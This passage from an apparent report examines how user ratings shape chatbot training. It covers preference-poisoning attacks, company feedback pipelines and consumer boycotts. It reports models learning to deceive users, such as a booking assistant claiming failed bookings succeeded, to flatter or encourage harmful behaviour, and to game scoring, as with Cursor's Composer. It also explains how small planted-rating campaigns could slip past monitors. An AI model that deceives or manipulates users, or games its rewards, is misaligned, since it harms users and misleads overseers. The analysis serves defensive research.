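A small group can also influence a model without trying to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to win approval from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users approved of harmful responses. For instance, one who was tempted to take drugs would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged it.

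The model learned to encourage such users. When only 2% of users were like this, it learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and gave the rest sensible advice. In a separate test, a booking assistant learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded, because customers who heard about the error tended to rate the assistant badly.

How the training examples were selected helps explain why 2% can matter. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that the 2024 method collected 160 conversations in each round and trained on only the ten rated best and the ten rated worst. At that rate, about three of the 160 would involve an easily pleased user. If all three received top ratings, they would make up 30% of the good examples. A company that trains only on its most enthusiastic ratings could give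 organized enthusiasts the same disproportionate influence.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant, instead of lying, began talking customers out of booking. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, often missed the problem. When 2% of users were easy to please, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

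They also suggest that users could deliberately train a model to misbehave only with people who share their profile. This would work poorly as a protest, because the misbehavior would affect the protesters and nobody else would notice it. It would be more useful to someone who wanted a model to drop its safeguards for them.

The 2026 follow-up by Eshuijs and colleagues covered 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with half of the simulated users easy to please. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when the chatbot was acting as a therapist, but more when it was giving general advice or discussing politics. Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training behaved about as badly in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, so the protection there seems to have come from safety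 training rather than size.

Their explanation is that a model learning from its own answers can strengthen only behaviour it already shows occasionally. Safety training makes harmful answers rare, so bad ratings have little to reward. This also explains why the attack on Zephyr worked. The attacker's request made the false statement an answer the model might give, so the attacker did not have to wait for it to come up naturally.

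The weakness of both studies is that all the feedback used in training came from simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users in conversation and found that the simulated ones were much more sycophantic, and even flattered the model more than it flattered them. Simulated raters may therefore be easier to win over than real ones. Still, feedback from real users has also biased a model in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes work to improve chatbots in public use, found that people often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up learned this bias. *CharacterFlywheel* used its predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, rather than training on them directly.

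### Spread beyond the rated question

A one-star rating on Google Play affects one app's average, and Google can restore that average by deleting the rating. A rating used to train a model can also affect answers that nobody rated, and its effects are harder to undo.

The attack on Zephyr depended on the effect of the ratings spreading modestly beyond the rated answers. The attacker rated answers to strangely worded requests, and the effect appeared when the researchers asked plain questions about the same subject. The spread was broader in the 2024 experiments with simulated users, where harmful habits that the model learned in one situation, such as conversations about drugs, consistently carried over to others of the same type and often to quite different ones.

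The effects of training on bad answers can spread much further than that. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, slightly more often when the wrong advice was subtle than when it was obvious. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that such damage spread widely but was usually strongest on tasks like the one in the training data. Both studies trained models on complete written answers, which carry far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so they are stronger evidence that narrow training can have broad effects than that a rating campaign would cause them.

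Two other experiments used preferences alone. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write lists of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love cats, served as the judge. For each set of five lists, the researchers calculated which one the instruction had made most likely and which least likely, and labelled these as the preferred and rejected answers. After training on the labels, the first model was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Reversing the labels made it less likely.

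A person reading the lists of numbers would have seen nothing about cats. But the effects were uneven, and much weaker for pandas, and the DPO training used up to 30,000 comparisons. Human campaigners also could not tell which list to prefer. The danger is more realistic when one AI system rates another's answers, as companies often have them do because it is cheaper than paying people.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which nobody changed any labels. The researchers started with 740,000 ordinary comparisons and used a model's calculations to choose 25,000 that together favoured a trait such as sycophancy. Several models became more sycophantic after training on this selection than after training on a random one. A set of ratings can thus skew a model's behaviour even if every rating is sincere. Any group of volunteers also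 selects what it rates, but far less precisely, and it is unclear whether their choices would have the same kind of effect.

Undoing the damage takes more work than deleting a review, but it looks possible. If a company has kept an earlier version of the model and the ratings, and can identify the suspect ones, it can retrain that version without them. It can also train the current model on good answers. In the 2026 study of bad advice, this usually brought harmful answers close to zero, even when the good answers came from a different kind of task.

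### Defences that researchers have proposed

The simplest defence is to leave users' ratings out of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that planted preferences can hardly affect group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a question and fixed rules score them, for example by checking a sum. An attacker has nowhere to plant ratings because the method uses none from outside. But the protection comes from the fixed rules, not GRPO itself. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with simulated users' satisfaction as the score, and their models learned to exploit the users. Fixed rules are also of little use for judging whether an answer is kind or clear, which are the qualities for which companies most need people's opinions.

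Other proposals accept that some ratings will be bad and try to limit the harm. The October 2026 paper on label-flip attacks proposes versions of DPO that are meant to withstand a limited number of reversed preferences, including deliberate reversals. A company would have to guess how many reversals to prepare for. A chatbot user can also do more than reverse existing labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that someone who can only flip labels in a fixed data set cannot create new comparisons. The attack on Zephyr, however, consisted entirely of new examples.

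*CleanRM* (2026) uses a few trustworthy ratings to correct a reward model trained on many unreliable ones. In its examples, chatbots trained with the corrected reward model responded safely to requests designed to trick them into harmful answers, while those trained with ordinary reward models did not. The method seems promising against widespread errors, but it would probably help less against a hundred planted ratings on an obscure subject, because the few trustworthy ratings might not cover that subject.

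*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes monitoring feedback as it arrives, much as Valve monitors reviews. Its warning signs include sudden bursts, ratings at suspiciously regular intervals, and a 400% jump in top ratings from one region. These signs are suited to detecting a large campaign or a careless script, but they would easily miss 200 planted ratings spread over a month in which a company received 100,000.

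The text of the rated conversations would be a better place to look for a small attack. Ribeiro's software identified review bombs partly by detecting when players began writing about something unusual for the game, and 200 approving ratings for answers about a nonexistent animal would be unusual for any chatbot. An attacker could vary the wording but would still have to repeat the planted claim, because the attack works by repetition.

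## How AI companies use user feedback

In the experiments on planted feedback, the researchers chose which ratings reached the model. Companies make that choice for commercial chatbots, and they publish only parts of the process. Meta has described its methods in the most detail. OpenAI explained much of its process after it had to withdraw an update that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make worse.

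### From a click to a changed model

When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps the whole rated conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

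Removing the link protects privacy but could weaken the company's defences. The influence limiter and Arena's tests for unusual voters both depend on an account's history. Anthropic could look for suspicious accounts before it removes the link, but its help page doesn't mention such a check.

Companies can choose which of the data they collect to train on. Meta first filters people's conversations with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for privacy and safety, according to *CharacterFlywheel*. It then drops prompts that closely resemble one another and limits each character to 3% of the sample. Meta did this to get a varied sample, but these steps would also weaken a campaign that repeated one request thousands of times. It is unclear whether Meta samples users' reactions in the same way.

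At Meta, trained annotators compare chatbot answers, and their choices train the main reward model. Smaller models predict how users will react. After adjusting the chatbot, Meta tests it internally, then gives the new version to about 10% of users for a week and compares them with another 10% who keep the old one.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broadly similar process at OpenAI. The company trains the model on good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Before a release, it runs automated tests, has staff try the model by hand, and gives the model to a small number of users in a trial. OpenAI judges the trial partly by these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so ratings can affect both training and the decision to release a model.

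| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Meta (AI characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for suspicious ratings | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | "Extensive filtering", no details |
| Role in training | One reward signal among several, weight undisclosed | May train models, method undisclosed | Helps to rank candidate answers |
| Role in release decisions | Counts in trials with users | Not described on its help page | Trials measure how much people use the product |

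None of these documents gives the number of ratings a company discards, or explains whether it looks for coordinated ones.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "too sycophant-y and annoying".

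OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published within days of the failure, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May OpenAI gave a more specific account. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

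Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and that three changes each shift the comparison by 0.08 towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 0.12 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.04 ahead, and training begins to favour it.

The first account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes a reward based on them as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, as it did when it collected reports of false answers to improve GPT-4. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a test of the same update without the thumbs reward. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

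OpenAI's checks failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. Its automated tests had good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because if people give flattery a thumbs-up in the training data, they will probably do so in a trial too.

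ChatGPT's users gave these ratings without the coordination a campaign needs. They pushed in the same direction because people often like to hear that they are right. More users would not have diluted the effect, since they would have had the same tendency. The episode is the best evidence so far that thumbs ratings can change a leading commercial model, which the experiments on small models could not establish. It is much weaker evidence that a small group could do the same, because the tendency was spread across a huge number of users and OpenAI itself decided how much weight to give their ratings.

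Claude's users seem to have a similar tendency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user comes away with distorted beliefs or acts against their own values. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and the pattern held across subjects. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

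After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials went well. That should give ratings less influence over releases. The company also said it might let volunteers try some models before release, which could have the opposite effect, because an organized group can volunteer in large numbers.

### Training on hearts

Meta has run a more controlled test of a reward based on users' reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one.

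Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so a random million would contain about 1,000 hearts. The researchers instead built a training set of a million examples in which 100,000 had hearts. This is a sensible way to learn from rare events, but it gives each heart more influence. If 1,000 organized users gave ten hearts each and Meta added all 10,000 to the set, they would make up about 9% of its hearts. The share would be smaller if Meta sampled from a much larger pool.

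Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, but varied the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
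| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The chatbot gained the extra hearts mostly by becoming more cheerful. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't.

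A twofold difference in hearts was thus enough to create a visible habit. Campaigners might exploit this by giving hearts to answers that share an easily recognized feature. The researchers kept hostile examples in the training data, since filtering out those that rewarded unsafe answers had helped only slightly, and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage. That reward would not necessarily stop a campaign, because it penalizes harmful answers and a campaign could promote something harmless, such as a slogan or a favourite brand.

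The hearts contained useful information. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. New users who gave hearts more often were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so it measured pleasantness better than accuracy.

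### Four reasons not to train directly on reactions

The Meta team behind *CharacterFlywheel* reached a stricter conclusion. It tried to predict five reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The team decided that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons:

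- People often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- As noted earlier, the predictor favours the flattery and goodbyes that end many conversations.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies with the activity. It differs between romantic role-play and image requests, for example, so the predictor can guess the rating from the activity without judging the answer.
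- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

These biases can all arise with honest raters. The third could also help a campaign. If protesters gave every romantic role-play a low rating, the predictor might learn to score all such conversations low, even good ones.

Meta kept two of the predictions, whether a user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will continue the conversation, but used them only to help rank candidate answers. A model writes several answers to one prompt, the reward models score them, and the best one enters the training data if its score is high enough. Comparing answers to the same prompt in the same conversation reduces the last two biases. Planted ratings also cannot promote an answer that isn't among the candidates, though they could still decide between two that the main reward model scores about equally.

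The main reward model scored the twelfth version of the chatbot higher than the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the trial with real users, the people who used the chatbot used it 2.9% less. The team now treats a result above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far. This check might also catch a large campaign that pushed the result unusually high, but a few hundred ratings on one subject would hardly affect it.

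Researchers on both Meta projects agree that reactions reward goodbyes and discourage questions, but they chose different remedies. Han and colleagues reduced the weight on hearts until the side effects looked acceptable, while the later team stopped using reactions as a direct reward. The second approach is safer against planted feedback because a company that only adjusts the weight has to guess how biased the ratings are.

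### Products that learn from what users do

Some products learn from users' behaviour instead of asking for ratings. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

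0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training on a more complicated version of this reward produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Each round of releasing a new version and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks, and could release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor tests each version for serious declines in quality before releasing it. In one comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

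A small group has less influence over a system like Tab, because almost all of its users rate it. If 0.1% of users organize but use Tab as much as everyone else, they supply about 0.1% of its feedback. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a 1% feedback rate, a group of the same relative size supplied 9.1%. Giving dishonest feedback is also more inconvenient, because it means accepting bad code, though an attacker could do that in a throwaway project.

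User behaviour can also mislead a model. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed its scoring. Meta's predictors had the opposite problem and undervalued questions.

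Fast retraining helps both attackers and defenders. Campaigners could see within a day whether they had changed the model, instead of waiting months for the next release. Cursor would have only a few hours to notice planted feedback before training on it, but it could also release a corrected version the same day.

### Who gives feedback, and what it is worth

Cooper and Zafiroglu sought people who gave feedback, so the 76% of their respondents who had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons cannot be used to estimate its overall feedback rate. Of those who had used the buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Meta's 0.1% is much lower partly because it counts hearts per message and giving a heart takes an extra step. OpenAI's own accounts do not include a feedback rate for ChatGPT, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a group would have to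 be to influence it.

More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men, so they were not representative of the public. Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had previously used AI or data science tools were more likely to write comments. Campaigners recruited from an AI forum would therefore resemble the people who already give the most feedback. They might also find it easy to recruit others, since 35% of the 78 respondents who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features said they hadn't known about them, the most common reason given.

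A company worried about manipulation could ignore its users and have AI systems judge the answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures what the company might lose by doing this. The researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. The researchers also tested 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had objected to an answer.

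| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Most of the simulated comments explained how to fix the error, and a thumbs-down doesn't include that information. But a thumbs-down alone may still be useful. In a smaller test, telling the models only that their answers were wrong raised the larger model's success rate by about 3 percentage points and the smaller model's by 10.

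The researchers then took the cases that the larger model had fixed only with feedback and asked a stronger model to choose between the corrected and uncorrected answers. It chose the corrected answer in 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges had the most trouble with errors that models could not fix without help, and tended to reward improvements in style.

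The figures for real conversations are less certain, because human checkers often disagreed with the software that decided whether a problem had been fixed. The models also used the feedback only to revise a single answer, and the researchers did not test whether training on it would bring the same benefit. Still, the result suggests that if a company tries to filter out campaigns by having an AI system judge which complaints are justified, the system may reject those that contain information it lacks.

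### Private ratings and public scores

The lack of a public score is the biggest obstacle for organizers. A hundred thousand thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT would put little public pressure on OpenAI, and the organizers could not prove to a reporter that the ratings existed. The public is less affected, because unhappy users can still complain in app stores and on social media.

Users also cannot see one another's ratings, so a campaign is less likely to provoke counter-bombing or to gather momentum as the one against DingTalk did. Without these influences, ratings should be more independent and so more useful for training. But outsiders cannot examine ChatGPT's ratings the way researchers have examined public reviews, so they cannot find out whether a wave of complaints came from real users or whether OpenAI was right to ignore it.

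A chatbot user also isn't told if the company discards a rating. As on Arena, this mainly hinders manipulators, but it prevents honest users from objecting when a filter removes their ratings by mistake.

An AI company judges complaints about itself, which does little to hinder organizers but removes the most important check on the company. Valve, which runs Steam, usually rules on complaints about other companies' games, while OpenAI handles complaints about its own product. If thousands of users gave every ChatGPT answer a thumbs-down to protest a price rise, OpenAI would be right to leave those ratings out of training, since they contain no information about the answers. But Steam would have left the protest on the page for others to read, whereas other ChatGPT users would never see it.

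AI companies have a reason to discount ratings fairly, because they will build worse products if they throw away genuine complaints. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, partly because of user feedback. The incentive is weaker when a fault affects only a small minority of users, or when the complaint is about the company's policies. Yelp publishes how many reviews it receives and what share it removes or leaves out of its ratings. An AI company could do the same for thumbs ratings without telling attackers how its filters work.

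## Campaigns against AI companies so far

Only the AI company can see a thumbs-down, so people angry at a company have mostly protested in public, by posting app-store reviews, complaining on forums and cancelling subscriptions. The best-documented wave of bad reviews hit ChatGPT in early 2026 over a military contract. Earlier protests by devoted users of two chatbots, GPT-4o and Replika, made narrower demands and won more concessions, at least for a while.

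### One-star reviews over a Pentagon contract

On Friday 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Reddit users soon urged one another to "Cancel and Delete" ChatGPT, according to Ekpotu's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (2026).

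Most reports of the backlash relied on percentages from Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT on Apple's App Store rose 775% on Saturday and another 100% on Sunday, while five-star reviews fell by half. Uninstalls by American users rose 295% from Friday to Saturday.

All of these are rates of change. Lee gives one absolute number, more than 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday 2 March, which was 480% more than on Sunday. The earlier days can be worked out from it:

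| Day | Change from the day before | One-star reviews, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 February | – | 50 |
| Saturday 28 February | +775% | 430 |
| Sunday 1 March | +100% | 860 |
| Monday 2 March | +480% | 5,000 |

The widely quoted 775% increase therefore amounted to fewer than 400 additional reviews, and most of the one-star reviews came on Monday. About 6,300 were posted over the three days, compared with more than 200,000 negative reviews for *Helldivers 2*. Apple's store also lets people leave a star rating without writing a review, so the number of one-star ratings was probably higher.

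This may not have been a review bomb. Posters in the Reddit threads called on others to cancel and delete, and nobody seems to have traced who, if anyone, first called for one-star reviews.

There is no absolute figure for the uninstalls. Ekpotu states that OpenAI lost "millions" of customers in a weekend because of the contract, but no figure supports this. Lee's figures for daily use suggest a smaller loss. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but some of that may be an ordinary weekend dip, since use was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on Monday.

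The clearest change was in downloads. Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States on Saturday, and on Monday Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users.

### Why OpenAI changed the contract

On Monday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would amend the deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives both versions. The original barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The addition prohibits intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and covers personal data bought from commercial sources, such as location records. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

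*Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, linked this directly to the ratings, saying that the growth in one-star reviews had forced OpenAI "to do damage control". The timing makes that doubtful. Altman had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the two sides had agreed on new wording by Monday night. By the end of Sunday, ChatGPT had received only about 1,300 one-star reviews since the deal. The 5,000 one-star reviews arrived on the day of the announcement, too late to have started the talks.

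OpenAI faced heavier pressure from outside the app stores. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reported that employees publicly questioned the deal. Employees are much harder to replace than app-store ratings. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Altman answered critics on X over the weekend, and subscribers were leaving for a competitor. He later wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the deal out and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

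OpenAI says that the Pentagon had agreed with it about surveillance all along and that the new language only made this explicit. That may be partly true, since a Pentagon official told Axios much the same thing. The official's account also suggests that the Pentagon gave up little by accepting the change.

Many reviewers wanted OpenAI to leave the deal, but it stayed. The new clause prohibits only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which may not cover data about Americans that analysts collect while looking for someone else. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's shifting messages that week had raised further doubts about what it would do for the government. The episode fits the pattern in the older cases, where companies conceded only what mattered little to them, but it is weak evidence that the reviews themselves achieved anything.

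### What a wave does to a score based on millions of ratings

ChatGPT's public score hardly noticed any of this, and arithmetic explains why. *ChatGPT Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page on a software directory that copies figures from Google Play, gives 67,326,998 ratings and an average of 4.8 on 5 November 2026. If 100,000 people then gave the app one star, a plain average would fall by:

100,000 / 67,426,998 × (4.8 − 1) ≈ 0.006

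A copy of ChatGPT's page in Apple's American App Store from about June showed an average of 4.8 from 8.3 million ratings. By early November, Sensor Tower counted 11,881,427 ratings, with an average of 4.82.

| | Google Play | Apple, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in early November 2026 | 67.3 million | 11.9 million |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.82 |
| Effect of 100,000 more one-star ratings | −0.006 | −0.03 |
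| One-star ratings needed to make the displayed score 4.7 | About 900,000 | About 236,000 |

The figure of 900,000 is based on a Google average of exactly 4.80. The store rounds the average, so the true number could be anywhere from very small, if the average is already close to 4.75, to about 1.8 million. On Apple's store, the roughly 6,300 one-star reviews posted from 28 February to 2 March would have lowered an average based on 8.3 million ratings by about 0.003, so ChatGPT's score that week would not have shown how the protest was going.

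Google Play gives recent ratings more weight, though, so a plain lifetime average is the wrong model for it. The effect shows up in AppGoblin's *ChatGPT*, a tracker page that covers a year apparently ending in April 2026. The page lists 43.76 million ratings, which have a plain average of 4.67, but reports a score of 4.79. A wave could therefore lower the score by more than 0.006 at first.

A score based only on recent weeks would have dropped clearly during the protest, then recovered. The size of the drop would have depended on how fast other ratings arrived. Tech Dev Notes, another tracker, recorded 829,500 new Google Play ratings in one week in about May. If another 100,000 one-star ratings had arrived that week and the rest averaged 4.8, the week's average would have been 4.39. The score AppGoblin reported instead rose from 4.73 to 4.79 over a year that seems to include the March wave.

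### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT boycott began in early February 2026, before the Pentagon deal. It spread through Reddit, Instagram and websites where people pledged to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. Many organizers objected to political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Others objected to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model. At the time, the organizers claimed about 17,000 pledges, a figure that TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called difficult to verify.

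QuitGPT was a small campaign until the Pentagon deal made it famous. By 2 March it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), and the claim later reached 2.5 million. But its count included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that "I cancelled my subscription" was only one of several boxes that visitors to the campaign's website could tick, and that the counter seemed to include anyone who had ticked any of them.

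A sympathetic newsletter, *Raving Against the Machine*, later wrote that over four million people had cancelled subscriptions. That would have been about 8% of the 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI reported just before the Pentagon deal. The newsletter more likely mistook the campaign's count of all actions for a count of cancellations.

OpenAI kept growing. In February it had 900 million weekly users, 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to Search Engine Land. By early December OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Its weekly user count rose by an average of more than a million a day over those months. If four million people really did leave for good, growth at that rate replaced them in less than a week.

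ChatGPT's market share is harder to interpret. Sunil (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time*, reported the drop in June, but the boycott may not have caused it. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's June figures as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

But ChatGPT's share began falling long before QuitGPT. Apptopia, a competitor of Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT's share of app use at 45.3% at the start of 2026, down from 69.1% a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). The two firms evidently measure different things, since Apptopia's figure was below 50% months before Sensor Tower's was. The research firm Graphite's estimate was much higher, at over 81% of all sessions on six chatbots in September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

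ChatGPT's share can also fall while its number of users grows. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly app users in June, 62% more than a year before, but Claude's monthly users grew by 640%, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). A person who keeps using ChatGPT and adds Claude lowers ChatGPT's share. The protest may well have helped Claude, whose downloads jumped that weekend, more than it hurt ChatGPT, but nobody can say how fast either would have grown without it.

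QuitGPT was still going in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as a youth-led movement concerned about OpenAI's power as the company prepared to go public. In September, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for a boycott of the whole technology, mainly because of its dangers. These broader aims are harder to satisfy, since OpenAI can't stop being powerful on demand in the way that it could reword a contract in a weekend.

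### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The campaign for GPT-4o asked only for the model's return. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Some people had built their working routines around GPT-4o, while others thought of it as a friend or partner and found its replacement cold. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April, and the model's warmth was a large part of what these users missed.

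Users who wanted GPT-4o back organized on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. When Altman took questions on Reddit the day after GPT-5's launch, many of them asked for the old model. OpenAI gave way almost at once. It promised to restore GPT-4o and did so within days, but only for paying subscribers. It then made GPT-5 friendlier, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

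In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users signed petitions and protested on the same sites, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was, because only paying users could still select GPT-4o, and they were about one in 15 of all users in February. If the 0.1% was a share of all users, it came to 1–2% of those who could select the model, and probably to several hundred thousand people. The group OpenAI had upset in August, when GPT-4o had been the default for everybody, was much larger.

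Keeping GPT-4o had also become riskier since August, when OpenAI could undo its decision by putting an option back in a menu. Families had sued OpenAI over suicides that they blamed partly on conversations with the model, so restoring it again would have meant defending it in court while promoting it to the people most attached to it.

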